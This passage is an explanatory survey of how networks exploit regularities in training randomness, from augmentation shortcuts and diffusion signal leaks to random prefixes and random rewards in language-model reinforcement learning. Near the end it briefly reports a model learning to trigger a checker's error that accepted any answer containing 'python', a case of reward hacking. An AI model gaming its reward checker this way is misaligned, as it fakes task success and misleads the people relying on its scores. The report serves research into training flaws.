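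Chou trained 522 small vision transformers to measure how the choice of crops affects accuracy. With a minimum crop area of 5% and 30 passes through ImageNet, the TensorFlow crops gave 65.6% accuracy and the PyTorch crops 67.4%. After 300 passes, both gave about 79.7%. Short training worked best with a minimum area of 25% or more, and long training with 5% or less. The smallest crops mattered most, as distributions of crop area with the same 5th percentile gave similar accuracy even when the rest of the distribution differed.

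### Colours that give away the match

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The program makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph, and the network has to give similar outputs for copies of the same photograph and different outputs for copies of different ones. For a copy a whose match is b, the loss is

−ln [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(a, k)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity of two outputs, τ is a scaling constant and k runs over all the other copies in the batch, including b. The loss is low whenever b scores far above the rest, regardless of which property the network used to find it. The augmentations therefore do more here than in ordinary classification. As *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations* (2026) notes, they entirely determine which differences the network learns to ignore.

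Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced SimCLR, a widely used version of contrastive learning, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. They noticed that two random crops of a photograph may show different things but usually have similar colours. In their examples, a histogram of pixel intensities was enough to tell which crops came from the same photograph. A network could therefore match the crops without recognising any object. To prevent this, SimCLR also changes the colours of each crop at random.

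To measure what the network had learned, Chen and colleagues froze it and trained a simple linear classifier on its outputs. Strengthening the colour changes from an eighth of the standard strength to full strength raised the classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same increase lowered the accuracy of networks trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. A colour histogram rarely reveals the correct label, so those networks had not been using it as a shortcut.

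This contrast supports the histogram explanation only indirectly, because a harder matching task could improve the features for other reasons. Chen and colleagues wrote only that networks "may exploit this shortcut". Changing the colours is also not enough by itself. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites SimCLR's accuracy as 18.8% with colour changes alone and 56.3% with crops and colour changes together. With any single type of alteration, the networks could match the copies almost perfectly but still learned poor features.

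*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) warns that when augmentations are weak, a network can satisfy the training objective by encoding only low-level image statistics. Stronger colour augmentation can help, but a network that learns to ignore colour will have more trouble telling a lemon from a lime.

### Sentence pairs of equal length

SimCSE, a 2021 method, applies contrastive learning to sentences. It runs each sentence through a language model such as BERT twice, with dropout deleting different activations each time, and treats the two outputs as a match. Dropout never changes the number of tokens, so matched outputs always come from inputs of the same length, while two different sentences usually differ in length. Transformers receive each token's position as part of their input, which makes length easy to detect.

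In *ESimCSE*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested whether the trained SimCSE model overrates the similarity of sentences that are close in length. They compared its scores with human similarity ratings of sentence pairs from seven datasets. The average gap was 18.18 points for pairs whose lengths differed by three or less, and 16.34 points for other pairs. This fits the hypothesis, but the difference is under two points, and the two groups may also differ in ways other than length.

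The remedy was to repeat a few random words or word pieces in one copy of each sentence, which changes its length but hardly its meaning. On one development set, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 82.45 to 84.09. The complete method improved the average on the seven test sets by 2.02 points, but it also compares each sentence with many more non-matching ones, so that improvement can't all be attributed to the length fix.

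Varying the length is not enough, because the copies also have to keep their meaning. In another of the paper's comparisons, inserting random common words such as "the" instead of repeating words still varied the length, but the score on the development set was only 81.72. Some of the benefit of repetition may come from making the two copies less alike, which would help even without a length cue.

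*Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak, 2025) compared dropout pairs with crop pairs, each made of two different passages of two sentences from the same document. The passages in a crop pair can differ in both length and wording. After training on about 24,000 scientific abstracts, the model that used crop pairs did better on 16 of 19 tasks and averaged 51.8%, compared with 46.9% for dropout pairs. This comparison doesn't isolate the length cue, but it weakens the case for dropout pairs, which researchers still use. The best current models for comparing texts learn mostly from pairs that belong together, such as questions and their answers, and one of them scored 63.5% on the same tasks.

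### Augmentations that leak into generated images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these images from real photographs. The generator learns to make images that fool the discriminator. If there are too few photographs, the discriminator memorises them and its feedback becomes useless to the generator. Augmenting the photographs makes memorisation harder, but the generator then learns to imitate the augmented photographs, which researchers call leaking. Adding noise to the photographs, for example, makes the generated images noisy too.

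In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), Karras, Aittala and colleagues instead altered every image that the discriminator saw, whether real or generated. The generator can still learn to make clean images, provided that any two different distributions of images remain different after the alteration, even if individual images can't be restored. Replacing 90% of images with black squares meets this condition, because the other 10% still show what the originals look like.

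Random rotation can break the condition. Suppose the real photographs are all upright, and the program rotates each image with probability p, choosing 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal odds. If a share u of the images were upright before this step, the share that is upright afterwards is

(1 − p)u + p/4

Suppose the real photographs are all upright (u = 1) and a generator draws everything upside down (u = 0). At p = 0.8, 40% of the altered photographs are upright but only 20% of the altered generated images are, so the discriminator can detect the mistake. At p = 1, both shares are 25%, and nothing in the training favours upright images. At p = 0.95, the shares are about 29% and 24%, a difference that is hard to detect in practice.

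The experiments followed this pattern. The generated images were always correctly oriented when p was below about 0.85, but near p = 1 the generator settled on an orientation at random. Colour changes gave similar results, and Karras and colleagues concluded that leaks are unlikely below p = 0.8. They also tested an earlier method that trains the discriminator to ignore an alteration, which leaves the generator free to produce it. With small sideways or vertical shifts, the generated faces were also shifted, and the average of 10,000 of them was visibly blurred.

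A 2025 survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, still presents Karras and colleagues' approach as a way to prevent leaks. *SDXL* (2023) reports that random cropping can also leak into the pictures generated by a diffusion model, which has no discriminator. As a different remedy, its developers gave the model the position of each crop as an extra input, which lets users choose how cropped a new picture should look.

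*Boosting Resolution Generalization of Diffusion Transformers with Randomized Positional Encodings* (2025) also supplies the crop coordinates. Mirroring needs similar care because a mirrored photograph no longer matches a caption that mentions left or right. *On Improved Conditioning Mechanisms and Pre-training Strategies for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that a model may confuse left and right unless it also receives an input indicating whether the picture is mirrored.

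### Dimensions reserved for the mask symbol

Like BERT, RoBERTa learns by filling in masked words. The training program replaces a random 15% of the tokens with a mask symbol, which is usually absent from the texts people later give the model.

Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, looked for traces of the mask symbol in RoBERTa, which represents each token with 768 numbers. They ran about five million tokens of text through the model twice, once with masks and once intact. For each layer, they calculated the effective rank, the smallest number of directions that account for 90% of the variance in the representations. The effective rank was lower for the intact text in nearly all layers, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The model therefore uses some directions mainly for mask symbols.

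At the input, mask symbols differ only in position, so they vary along few directions. By the last layer, they must support predictions across the whole vocabulary, which takes many directions. Meng and colleagues proved that the masks can't get all of these directions from the real tokens. If they did, repeated averaging by the attention layers would make their representations increasingly alike, until they varied along only one direction. The proof leaves out the feed-forward layers and the connections that carry information past each layer, so the measurement is stronger evidence. But it doesn't show that real tokens never use the other directions, because effective rank ignores the last 10% of the variance.

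To test whether this matters, Meng and colleagues trained a model whose main network never received the mask symbol. A small second network took the main network's outputs and the masked positions and made the predictions. They discarded it after pretraining. The model averaged 86.1 on a set of language tasks, compared with 85.2 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same text, and its share of exact answers in a reading test was 81.1%, compared with 78.3%. Adding the second network while keeping the masks in the main one gave 85.1 on the language tasks, so the extra network did not explain the gain. Performance also fell steadily as the researchers put more of the masks back into the main network.

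Replacing the masks with random real tokens also gave 85.1. With random tokens, the network doesn't reserve directions for a special symbol, but the context contains wrong words. But random tokens had worked better than a mask marker in the small model trained repeatedly on limited text, so the best choice depends on the training task.

Most large language models today predict the next token and are trained without a mask symbol. Masks may return as text becomes scarce, since Xu and colleagues found that randomly masked copies of the training text help these models too. The effective-rank test would be worth repeating on models trained with such copies.

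Masked diffusion language models have a different problem, because they generate text by filling in masks and so still need the mask symbol after training. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) found that adding many masks after the text can significantly weaken these models' comprehension of it. Training the models further to make the same prediction regardless of the number of masks substantially reduced the problem.

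### Better on average, worse for some classes

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022) that an augmentation can improve average accuracy while harming particular classes. Random crops raised ResNet-50's overall ImageNet accuracy but lowered its accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. In a statistical test, cropping failed to improve 4.5% of the 1,000 classes with ResNet-50, 1.0% with a vision transformer and 0.1% with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, failed to improve far more classes (30.3% with ResNet-50), and dropout also affected classes unequally. Some of the harm therefore does not come from cropping out parts of the image.

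The harm also carried over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, froze them and fitted a linear classifier to identify 10,000 kinds of plants, animals and other organisms. Random crops in the original training reduced accuracy on one kind from 70% to 30%.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues argued in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) that much of the apparent harm came from ImageNet's labels. Each photograph has a single official label, even if several would be correct. When they accepted every correct label, the average drop in accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping even gave the highest accuracy.

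Some of the harm was real, and Kirichenko and colleagues traced it to overlap between classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but the label is still "car". The network then learns to call wheels cars, and its accuracy on the "wheel" class drops. About 10% of the confusions they examined were between unrelated classes, such as bath towels and pillows.

This also explains why an earlier remedy failed. Balestriero and colleagues turned off augmentation for the classes that lost accuracy. In this example that class is "wheel", but the misleading crops come from "car". When Kirichenko and colleagues tested that remedy, accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes fell from 53.9% to 43.0%. They then weakened the cropping for 50 classes that the network had begun to predict too often. Accuracy on the worst-affected classes rose to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell from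 76.8% to 76.7%.

*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) looks for similar effects in augmentations that blend several photographs. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that reduces the differences between classes, but Chou still lists confusion between similar classes as a risk of strong augmentation.

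### What stayed constant

In all of these cases, the alteration was random but something about it was constant. The crops varied, but they enlarged objects on average and always kept the photograph's colours and label. Dropout changed the activations but never the length of the sentence. Rotation at p = 1 produced the same mix of orientations whichever way the generator's images faced. The masked words were chosen at random, but the same symbol always replaced them.

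More samples from the same distribution would not have removed any of these regularities. The remedies that worked changed the regularity, for example by varying the colours or the sentence length, or by leaving some images unrotated. Engineers should therefore check what an augmentation leaves unchanged, as well as what it varies, before adding it.

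## When can a network read the random draw itself?

A network usually adapts to the noise distribution rather than to any single draw from it. But sometimes it can infer something about the particular random values it receives, or about the information they were meant to hide. Image generators are the best-documented case.

### Brightness that survives the noise

For each picture that a diffusion model trains on, the training program picks one of, typically, 1,000 levels of Gaussian noise and computes

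noisy input = a × picture + √(1 − a²) × noise

where a falls from almost 1 at the first level to almost 0 at the last. The network receives this input and the level, and predicts the noise. To generate a new picture, a sampling program starts with pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step, often over 25 to 50 steps.

This procedure assumes that the noisiest training inputs were pure noise too. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, showed that for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, they were

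0.068 × picture + 0.998 × noise

The surviving trace of the picture is called a signal leak.

The leak is nearly undetectable at any single position but clear in the average over many positions, as with the hundred thermometers. The first version of Stable Diffusion compresses each picture into four channels of 64 by 64 values. If one value is one unit higher, the noisy input at that position rises by 0.068, while the noise there has a standard deviation of about 1. Averaging a channel's 4,096 values shrinks the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 64, to about 0.016. If the whole channel is one unit higher, its average still rises by 0.068, which is more than four standard deviations.

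The network therefore learns to infer overall brightness and colour from the channel averages. When it generates a picture, it applies the same rule to pure noise, whose average is typically within 0.016 of zero. Dividing that average by 0.068 gives an estimated channel average within about 0.23 of the middle, whatever the prompt asks for. Lin and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's pictures always had a mean brightness near 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, even for prompts such as "Solid black color".

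*Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (Everaert, Fitsios and colleagues, 2023) extended the explanation from overall brightness to coarse patterns of light and colour. Natural pictures vary mostly in broad, smooth patches, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, so the broadest patterns are the last to disappear as noise is added. This is why Stable Diffusion's pictures also varied too little in colour from one area to another. Everaert and colleagues point out that a leak need not cause a bias. If the averages of real pictures varied as little as those of pure noise, the network's rule would give reasonable answers at generation time.

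Lin and colleagues compared the leak in three common noise schedules. The last column converts each one to the 64-by-64 example.

| Schedule | Share of the picture at the last level | Effect of a one-unit difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.068 | 4.4 |
| Linear | 0.0064 | 0.4 |
| Cosine | 0.00005 | 0.003 |

Some sampling programs made the mismatch worse by skipping the last level. With ten steps, a common method started at level 901 of 1,000, where the picture's share in training was about 0.12.

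### Removing the leak or supplying it

Lin and colleagues rescaled the schedule so that the last training input was pure noise, and made the sampling program start there. This required a different training target. If the input is pure noise, a network can predict the noise perfectly by copying its input, and it learns nothing about pictures. They used the target

v = a × noise − √(1 − a²) × picture

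which at the last level is simply the picture with its sign reversed. They also rescaled the step that strengthens the influence of the prompt, because it made pictures overexposed once the leak was gone.

After further training with these changes, Stable Diffusion could produce solid black images and white backgrounds. Its FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), was 21.66, compared with 22.96 for a model given the same further training without the changes. The two models differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. More directly, the corrected model's first prediction was almost the same whatever noise it received, which shows that the network had stopped using the draw at that noise level.

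An earlier remedy, offset noise, makes the average unreliable. The training program adds the same random number, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1, to every value in a channel. In the 64-by-64 example, a one-unit difference is then about 0.7 standard deviations. The network learns to ignore the average, so it can generate dark and bright pictures, but Lin and colleagues warn that their brightness may not match that of real pictures.

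Everaert and colleagues instead left the network unchanged and added an artificial leak to the starting noise, in the same proportion as in training. To choose the leak, they measured the three broadest patterns in 323 pictures and drew random values with similar statistics. Brightness and colour became slightly more varied, but because the leak was random, the brightness might no longer fit the prompt. A user can also set the leak by hand to choose the average colour.

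The method helped most with models fine-tuned to a particular style. One such model, trained on drawings with white backgrounds, did not produce white backgrounds when it started from pure noise, but it did when the starting noise included a leak modelled on 50 of the drawings. The network had learned the style but relied on a cue that the usual sampling program left out.

### From SDXL to current image generators

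SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, kept the flawed schedule. In *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3*, Ossa, Doğan and colleagues (2024) write that this taught the model that "there is always some signal in the noise". In their examples, SDXL compensated for a dark subject by adding an opposing colour to the background, or coloured hair and clothing in ways that contradicted the prompt.

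SDXL also makes larger pictures, so there are more values to average and the leak is easier to detect. Ossa and colleagues measure the noise by its standard deviation when the picture is kept at full strength, and SDXL's maximum was 14.6. At their standard size of 832 by 1,216 pixels, each channel has 104 by 152 values, so averaging reduces that noise to about 0.12. A one-unit difference in a channel's average is then more than eight standard deviations.

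Researchers retrained SDXL with noise of up to 20,000, but found that a maximum of around 136 to 317 was enough to stop the network from relying on the average. At those levels, a one-unit difference in the average is between 0.9 and 0.4 standard deviations of the noise's average. The averaging argument therefore predicts roughly where the dependence should disappear.

Most current image generators use a different formula. According to *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), advanced models generally use rectified flow, which mixes

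noisy input = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

The formula makes the input pure noise at t = 1, so no image signal leaks into it. *Diff2Flow* (2025) converted Stable Diffusion to this kind of training and reports that the grey bias disappeared, though its evidence is only example pictures.

The averaging problem still affects how developers choose the noise levels. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which describes Stable Diffusion 3, considers a picture with the same value at all n positions. Anyone who knows that the picture is uniform can estimate this value from the noisy input with a standard error of

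t / (1 − t) × 1/√n

Doubling the width and height halves the error, so the developers shifted training and sampling towards stronger noise for large pictures. Real pictures are not uniform, so the developers used human ratings to help choose the size of the shift.

Even when the endpoint has no leak, the network may get little training near it. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) shows that the shift used for Stable Diffusion 3 is equivalent to drawing t from a bell-shaped distribution that becomes very thin near t = 1. With channels of 128 by 128 values, a one-unit difference in a channel's average exceeds one standard deviation of the noise's average until t reaches about 0.992. Under the shifted distribution, only about one training example in ten thousand is noisier than that. The network is therefore rarely trained on inputs whose average is uninformative, and only tests on dark and bright prompts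 can show whether this causes a bias.

Even without a leak, the starting noise affects the picture, which is why one prompt can give many different results. In *Colorful-Noise*, Cohen, Abramovich and Shamir (2026) measured which parts of the noise matter in SDXL. They split ten draws into broad, medium and fine patterns, recombined them in all 1,000 ways and generated a picture from each combination. Pictures that shared the broad patterns looked alike. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the pictures clustered when grouped by a shared pattern, the broad patterns scored 0.375, the medium ones 0.031 and the fine ones −0.011.

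Cohen and colleagues then replaced the broad patterns in the noise with weakened ones from a real picture. Even with an empty prompt, SDXL produced pictures with similar colours and layout. The method also worked on FLUX.1-dev, a rectified-flow model, though that model tolerated only weaker changes. This sensitivity lets users control colour and layout, so it is a problem only when the starting noise restricts what they can get.

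Signal leaks may also help investigators trace a generated picture to its source. Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato (2026), in *Proto-LeakNet*, trained a classifier to identify which generator had produced a picture of a face. Its average AUC on known sources was 98.13%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. They attribute this to signal leaks, but their method adds only the small amounts of noise found at the first few levels, so the classifier could be using other traces that a generator leaves in its pictures.

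### Batch companions as a signature

Training programs usually process examples in randomly chosen batches. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, uses the whole batch to rescale each activation:

normalised activation = (activation − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

An example's output therefore depends on the other examples in its batch. Suppose a unit responds to green, and a batch happens to contain many forests. The unit's batch mean is then high, so every picture in the batch gets a lower normalised value than it would in a batch of street scenes.

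This small disturbance became a shortcut in MoCo, the contrastive learning method from *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019). MoCo uses separate encoders for the two altered copies of each photograph. It has to match the two copies, and the other candidates are stored outputs for photographs from earlier batches.

MoCo's training ran on eight processors, each of which normalised its own 32 photographs. Without a precaution, both copies of a photograph would be normalised with copies of the same 31 other photographs. Their outputs would then carry similar traces of the batch statistics, while the stored candidates, normalised with other photographs, would carry different traces. The network could use these traces to match the two copies without recognising anything in the photograph.

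The training curves fit this explanation. Accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9%, while accuracy on a separate test of how well the outputs distinguished ImageNet classes soon fell. The developers concluded that the batch statistics could act as a "signature". They shuffled the second copies among the processors before normalisation and restored the order afterwards, so that the two copies were normalised with different images. The shortcut then disappeared. An older design also supports the explanation. It compared each photograph with outputs saved from earlier batches, so its two copies never shared a batch, and it did not have the problem.

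The leak was harmful because it let the network solve the training task without learning useful features. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists several other remedies. SimCLR computes the statistics over all processors together, so every example in the batch gets the same ones. Other methods use long-run averages in one of the two encoders, or use layer normalisation, which depends only on the example's own activations.

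### Noise as a position marker

StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, adds a grid of random numbers to its activations at each layer, with one number for every pixel. These numbers can supply random fine detail, such as the exact placement of hairs. Each number is tied to a position in the image, not to the object shown there, so if the grid stays fixed while a face moves across the picture, any detail that comes from the grid stays in the same place.

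Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, observed this kind of "texture sticking" in StyleGAN2. When they changed the generator's input gradually, hair and fur stayed at the same pixels while the head moved beneath them. They list several unintended sources of information about position, including the per-pixel noise, the image borders and aliasing (faint traces of the pixel grid that remain when a network enlarges an image or applies a nonlinear function).

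Their experiments suggest that the noise was a minor cause at most. They shifted the generator's internal input and measured how closely the output shifted with it, on a decibel scale where higher is better. Removing the noise lowered the score slightly, from 16.23 to 15.81. The score reached 63.01 after they also dealt with the borders and aliasing and made some other changes. The typical error per pixel fell from about 0.3 to 0.0014, on a brightness range of 2.

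StyleGAN2 may have used the noise as a position marker even though removing it had little effect, because the network could have relied on the remaining borders and aliasing instead. Similarly, a language model can keep working after a head is ablated if a backup head replaces it. A cleaner test would add the noise back to the finished generator, where no other position markers remain. Karras and colleagues trace the sticking mainly to aliasing, which involves no randomness. Whatever its source, the sticking makes objects look less solid in animation, though it is invisible in a single picture.

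### Physics that stays fixed for a whole attempt

Reading the draw can be useful in robotics. Training a robot in a simulator is cheaper than on real hardware, but no simulator matches reality exactly. Engineers therefore use domain randomisation, which randomly varies simulated properties such as an object's size or surface friction.

OpenAI used this method in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). When trained without randomised images, the vision network that estimated the cube's orientation had an error of about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on the real robot. With randomised images, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on the real robot.

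The network that controlled the fingers also had a memory, which it could use to infer the physics. The simulator drew the physical properties at the start of each attempt and then kept them largely fixed. The network did not receive their values, but it could observe how the cube responded to each movement. One movement gave only a rough estimate of the friction, but averaging over many movements made the estimate more precise. If the simulator had instead drawn a new friction value before every movement, past movements would have contained no information about the friction in the next one.

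OpenAI's researchers found that the network's memory had come to encode some of the randomised properties. Nobody had trained it to report them, but the information helped it choose better movements.

The researchers also used a procedure that widened the ranges of the random properties as the network improved. They tested its effect on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target orientations, with at most 50 successes in a row.

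| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically widened ranges, equal training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically widened ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Wide ranges should make inference more valuable. If all simulated blocks behave much alike, one set of movements works for all of them, but if they differ greatly, the network gains more from inferring which kind the robot is holding. The table doesn't isolate this effect, because wider ranges could also teach movements that work on almost any block, and each result on the robot comes from only ten attempts. Resetting the network's memory during an attempt would help separate the two explanations, because the reset should disrupt movements that work on any block less than movements adjusted to one.

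### What makes a draw readable, and when that does harm

A network can use a draw if it can recover something about the random values and if knowing it lowers the loss. This can happen in at least three ways:

- **The draw is correlated with the target.** If the training program always chose darker noise for darker pictures, the noise would help to predict the picture. A signal leak has the same effect, because the supposedly random input is itself correlated with the picture.
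- **Two places that the network can compare share the draw.** Neither copy of a photograph in MoCo reveals its match alone, but the common batch statistics connect them.
- **The draw stays constant long enough for the network to infer it.** The robot's simulated physics lasts for a whole attempt. The fixed random labels that Zhang and colleagues used lasted for the whole of training, so networks could memorise them. A random prefix that stays in a language model's context while it writes could be usable for the same reason.

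The remedy may depend on how the network reads the draw. Engineers can make the noise strong enough to hide the target, give the compared examples separate draws, or draw new values more often.

Whether reading the draw does harm depends largely on whether the same connection exists when the network is in use. A real block has a fixed size and friction, just as a simulated one does, so a network that learned to infer them in simulation can also do so on the robot. Stable Diffusion's starting noise, however, contains no picture whose brightness the network could infer. MoCo's shortcut was harmful for a different reason. It replaced the learning that the task was meant to require, so keeping the same companions when the network was in use would not have improved its features.

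## Can random prefixes, random sampling and random rewards shape a language model?

A language model needs a source of randomness to give varied answers to the same prompt. Usually a program supplies it by sampling each output token. Researchers have also put random text in the prompt, which the model can use throughout its answer because the text stays in context. Random rewards in training contain no useful information, yet they have greatly raised some models' test scores.

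### Random choices at the output

Before picking a token, the program turns the model's logits z, its scores for the possible next tokens, into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 and all the others have negligible probability. The first token has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely token and so gives the same answer to the same prompt every time.

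Temperature adds randomness one token at a time, but a good answer may depend on a choice that affects many tokens. In the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the writer has to choose the last word before writing the question.

### Random prefixes in training

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, built small tasks with this structure. One, called Sibling Discovery, has five "parents" with 500 "children" each. The model has to name two children of the same parent and then the parent, and it has to infer the families from examples. There are about 1.2 million valid triplets, and the training set for the larger of their two main models contained 50,000.

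The parent comes last, but it determines which children fit together. If a model chooses the parent first, it has to learn only 2,500 links, one for each child, rather than over a million pairs of which child can follow another.

Nagarajan and colleagues scored each model by

creativity = different valid outputs that are not in the training data / all outputs

In one illustration, a model produces eight triplets. Three are invalid, two are in the training data and one repeats another output. The remaining two count, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25.

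Seed-conditioning puts a meaningless prefix, or seed, before each training example. By default, the seed is ten random capital letters. At test time, the model receives new letters. Without a seed, greedy decoding would produce the same triplet every time, so the score for 1,024 outputs could not exceed 1/1,024. With new seeds, greedy decoding produced varied and original triplets in both a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and a GPT-2 model with 86 million.

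Seeds did at least as well as temperature sampling in many settings. In the Gemma model, temperature sampling without seeds scored almost zero because the model kept giving the same few answers. A prefix of identical "pause" tokens, which gives the model extra computation but no randomness, did no better. In the GPT-2 model, ten-letter seeds worked better than four-letter ones.

The advantage over temperature sampling was less general. For the GPT-2 model, the advantage in two of the four tasks depended on a common setting that allows only the 50 most likely tokens at each step. Seeds did not help a diffusion language model, and they did not make news summaries more varied.

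Nagarajan and colleagues conjecture that a seed lets the model settle on one plan and write it out. Without a seed, the probabilities for the first token have to cover every plan the model might follow. In Sibling Discovery, for example, a seed could select the parent before the first child appears. They call this explanation speculative, and they do not yet understand why seeds supply any meaningful variety, since the letters have nothing to do with the example that follows them.

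Memorisation may be part of the answer. If training repeats the same pairs of seeds and examples, a network can lower its loss by learning which seed goes with which example. One model reproduced its training data perfectly when given the training seeds. Memorisation could explain why the network uses the seed, but not why an unfamiliar seed leads to a new valid triplet instead of nonsense.

Adding noise to prompts during training can also make a model's outputs more varied when it later receives clean prompts. Jung (2026), in *Noise Your Prompt*, trained diffusion language models to complete puzzles and added noise to the given clues in most examples. On a puzzle of placing queens on a 10-by-10 chessboard, the model trained with noise found an average of 73.8% of the valid solutions in 20 attempts, compared with 50.6% for a model trained on clean clues. The noise did not improve open-ended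 dialogue.

### Random strings without special training

Even a model that has never trained with seeds responds to random text. *Moir* (2026) reports this effect in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a model tuned for conversation. When the model's only input was the marker that starts a text, more than 52% of its outputs began with the same token, which opens the assistant's turn. With one random token in the prompt, the most common first token appeared in only 0.66% of outputs.

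*Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) describes a method called String Seed of Thought, in which the user tells the model to write a random string and then use it as a seed for the answer. The string comes from the model's own token sampling, so under greedy decoding it would be the same every time.

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a version in which a program supplies the string with its own method, in which the model lists the options for one decision at a time, such as a story's setting, and a random number generator picks one. The paper measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the number of truly different responses, and ignored low-quality responses. On open-ended chat prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 needed nearly 38 times fewer responses with the paper's method to match the variety of 256 responses written from random strings.

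A likely reason is that the string has no agreed meaning, whereas a random choice from a list has a definite effect. Nagarajan and colleagues tied each seed to an output during training, but an instruction doesn't specify what "aYn67" implies for a story.

Opus 4.8 scored 10.6 on chat prompts when it used a random number generator to choose from its own list, but 5.3 when it chose without one, because it favoured options near the middle. With outside randomness, three other models kept their variety even under greedy decoding. Models are therefore much better at turning random values into varied text than at producing random values themselves.

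### Learning from checked answers

Randomness in rewards affects the weights instead of a single answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. A common training method, GRPO, compares the answers within each group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

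Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the answers with positive advantages and lowers it for every token in the others.

Real checkers make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that their structure matters more than their frequency. If errors are random, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

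J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of correct answers rejected

If the checker's verdict is reversed on 40% of problems, J is 0.2. In one study, a model trained with this error rate still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors.

Errors with a pattern can do far more damage. In another experiment in the review, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to trigger this error, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct.

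### Rewards from a coin flip

If a coin flip decides each reward, the checker accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the correct ones. J is then zero, and training should teach nothing about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards*. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and by 29.1 with correct rewards.

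Other model families gained little. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

Part of the Qwen gain came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that this model did much better on MATH-500 without the usual chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Much of the apparent benefit of training came from the model adapting to the template and catching up with what it could already do without one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to the baselines in such papers, arguing that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

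### Why random rewards should cancel out

Suppose a model writes program code in 65 of 100 answers. Coin flips reward about half of the answers with code and half of those without. Training raises the probability of code more often than the probability of its absence, because code is more common, but it also lowers it more often. The average push is zero:

average push = average advantage × average gradient of the log-probability = 0

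The average factors in this way because the advantage is independent of the answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if the rewards are random and no training decision uses the checker, replacing the checker with any other leaves the training process statistically unchanged. This holds even for a checker that marks every wrong answer right. Any improvement must therefore come from something other than information in the reward.

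The weights move even when the average update is zero. As with label noise, each random step changes them, and the steps in one run need not cancel.

### How clipping breaks the symmetry

GRPO usually limits how far an update can profitably move the model from the version that wrote the answers. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A the advantage. With a common setting, each token contributes

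min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

to the quantity that training maximises. The clip function replaces values below 0.8 with 0.8 and values above 1.2 with 1.2. Once ρ exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token up. Once ρ is below 0.8, a negative advantage no longer pushes it down.

| Old probability | Upward push stops above | Downward push stops below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.68 |
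| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

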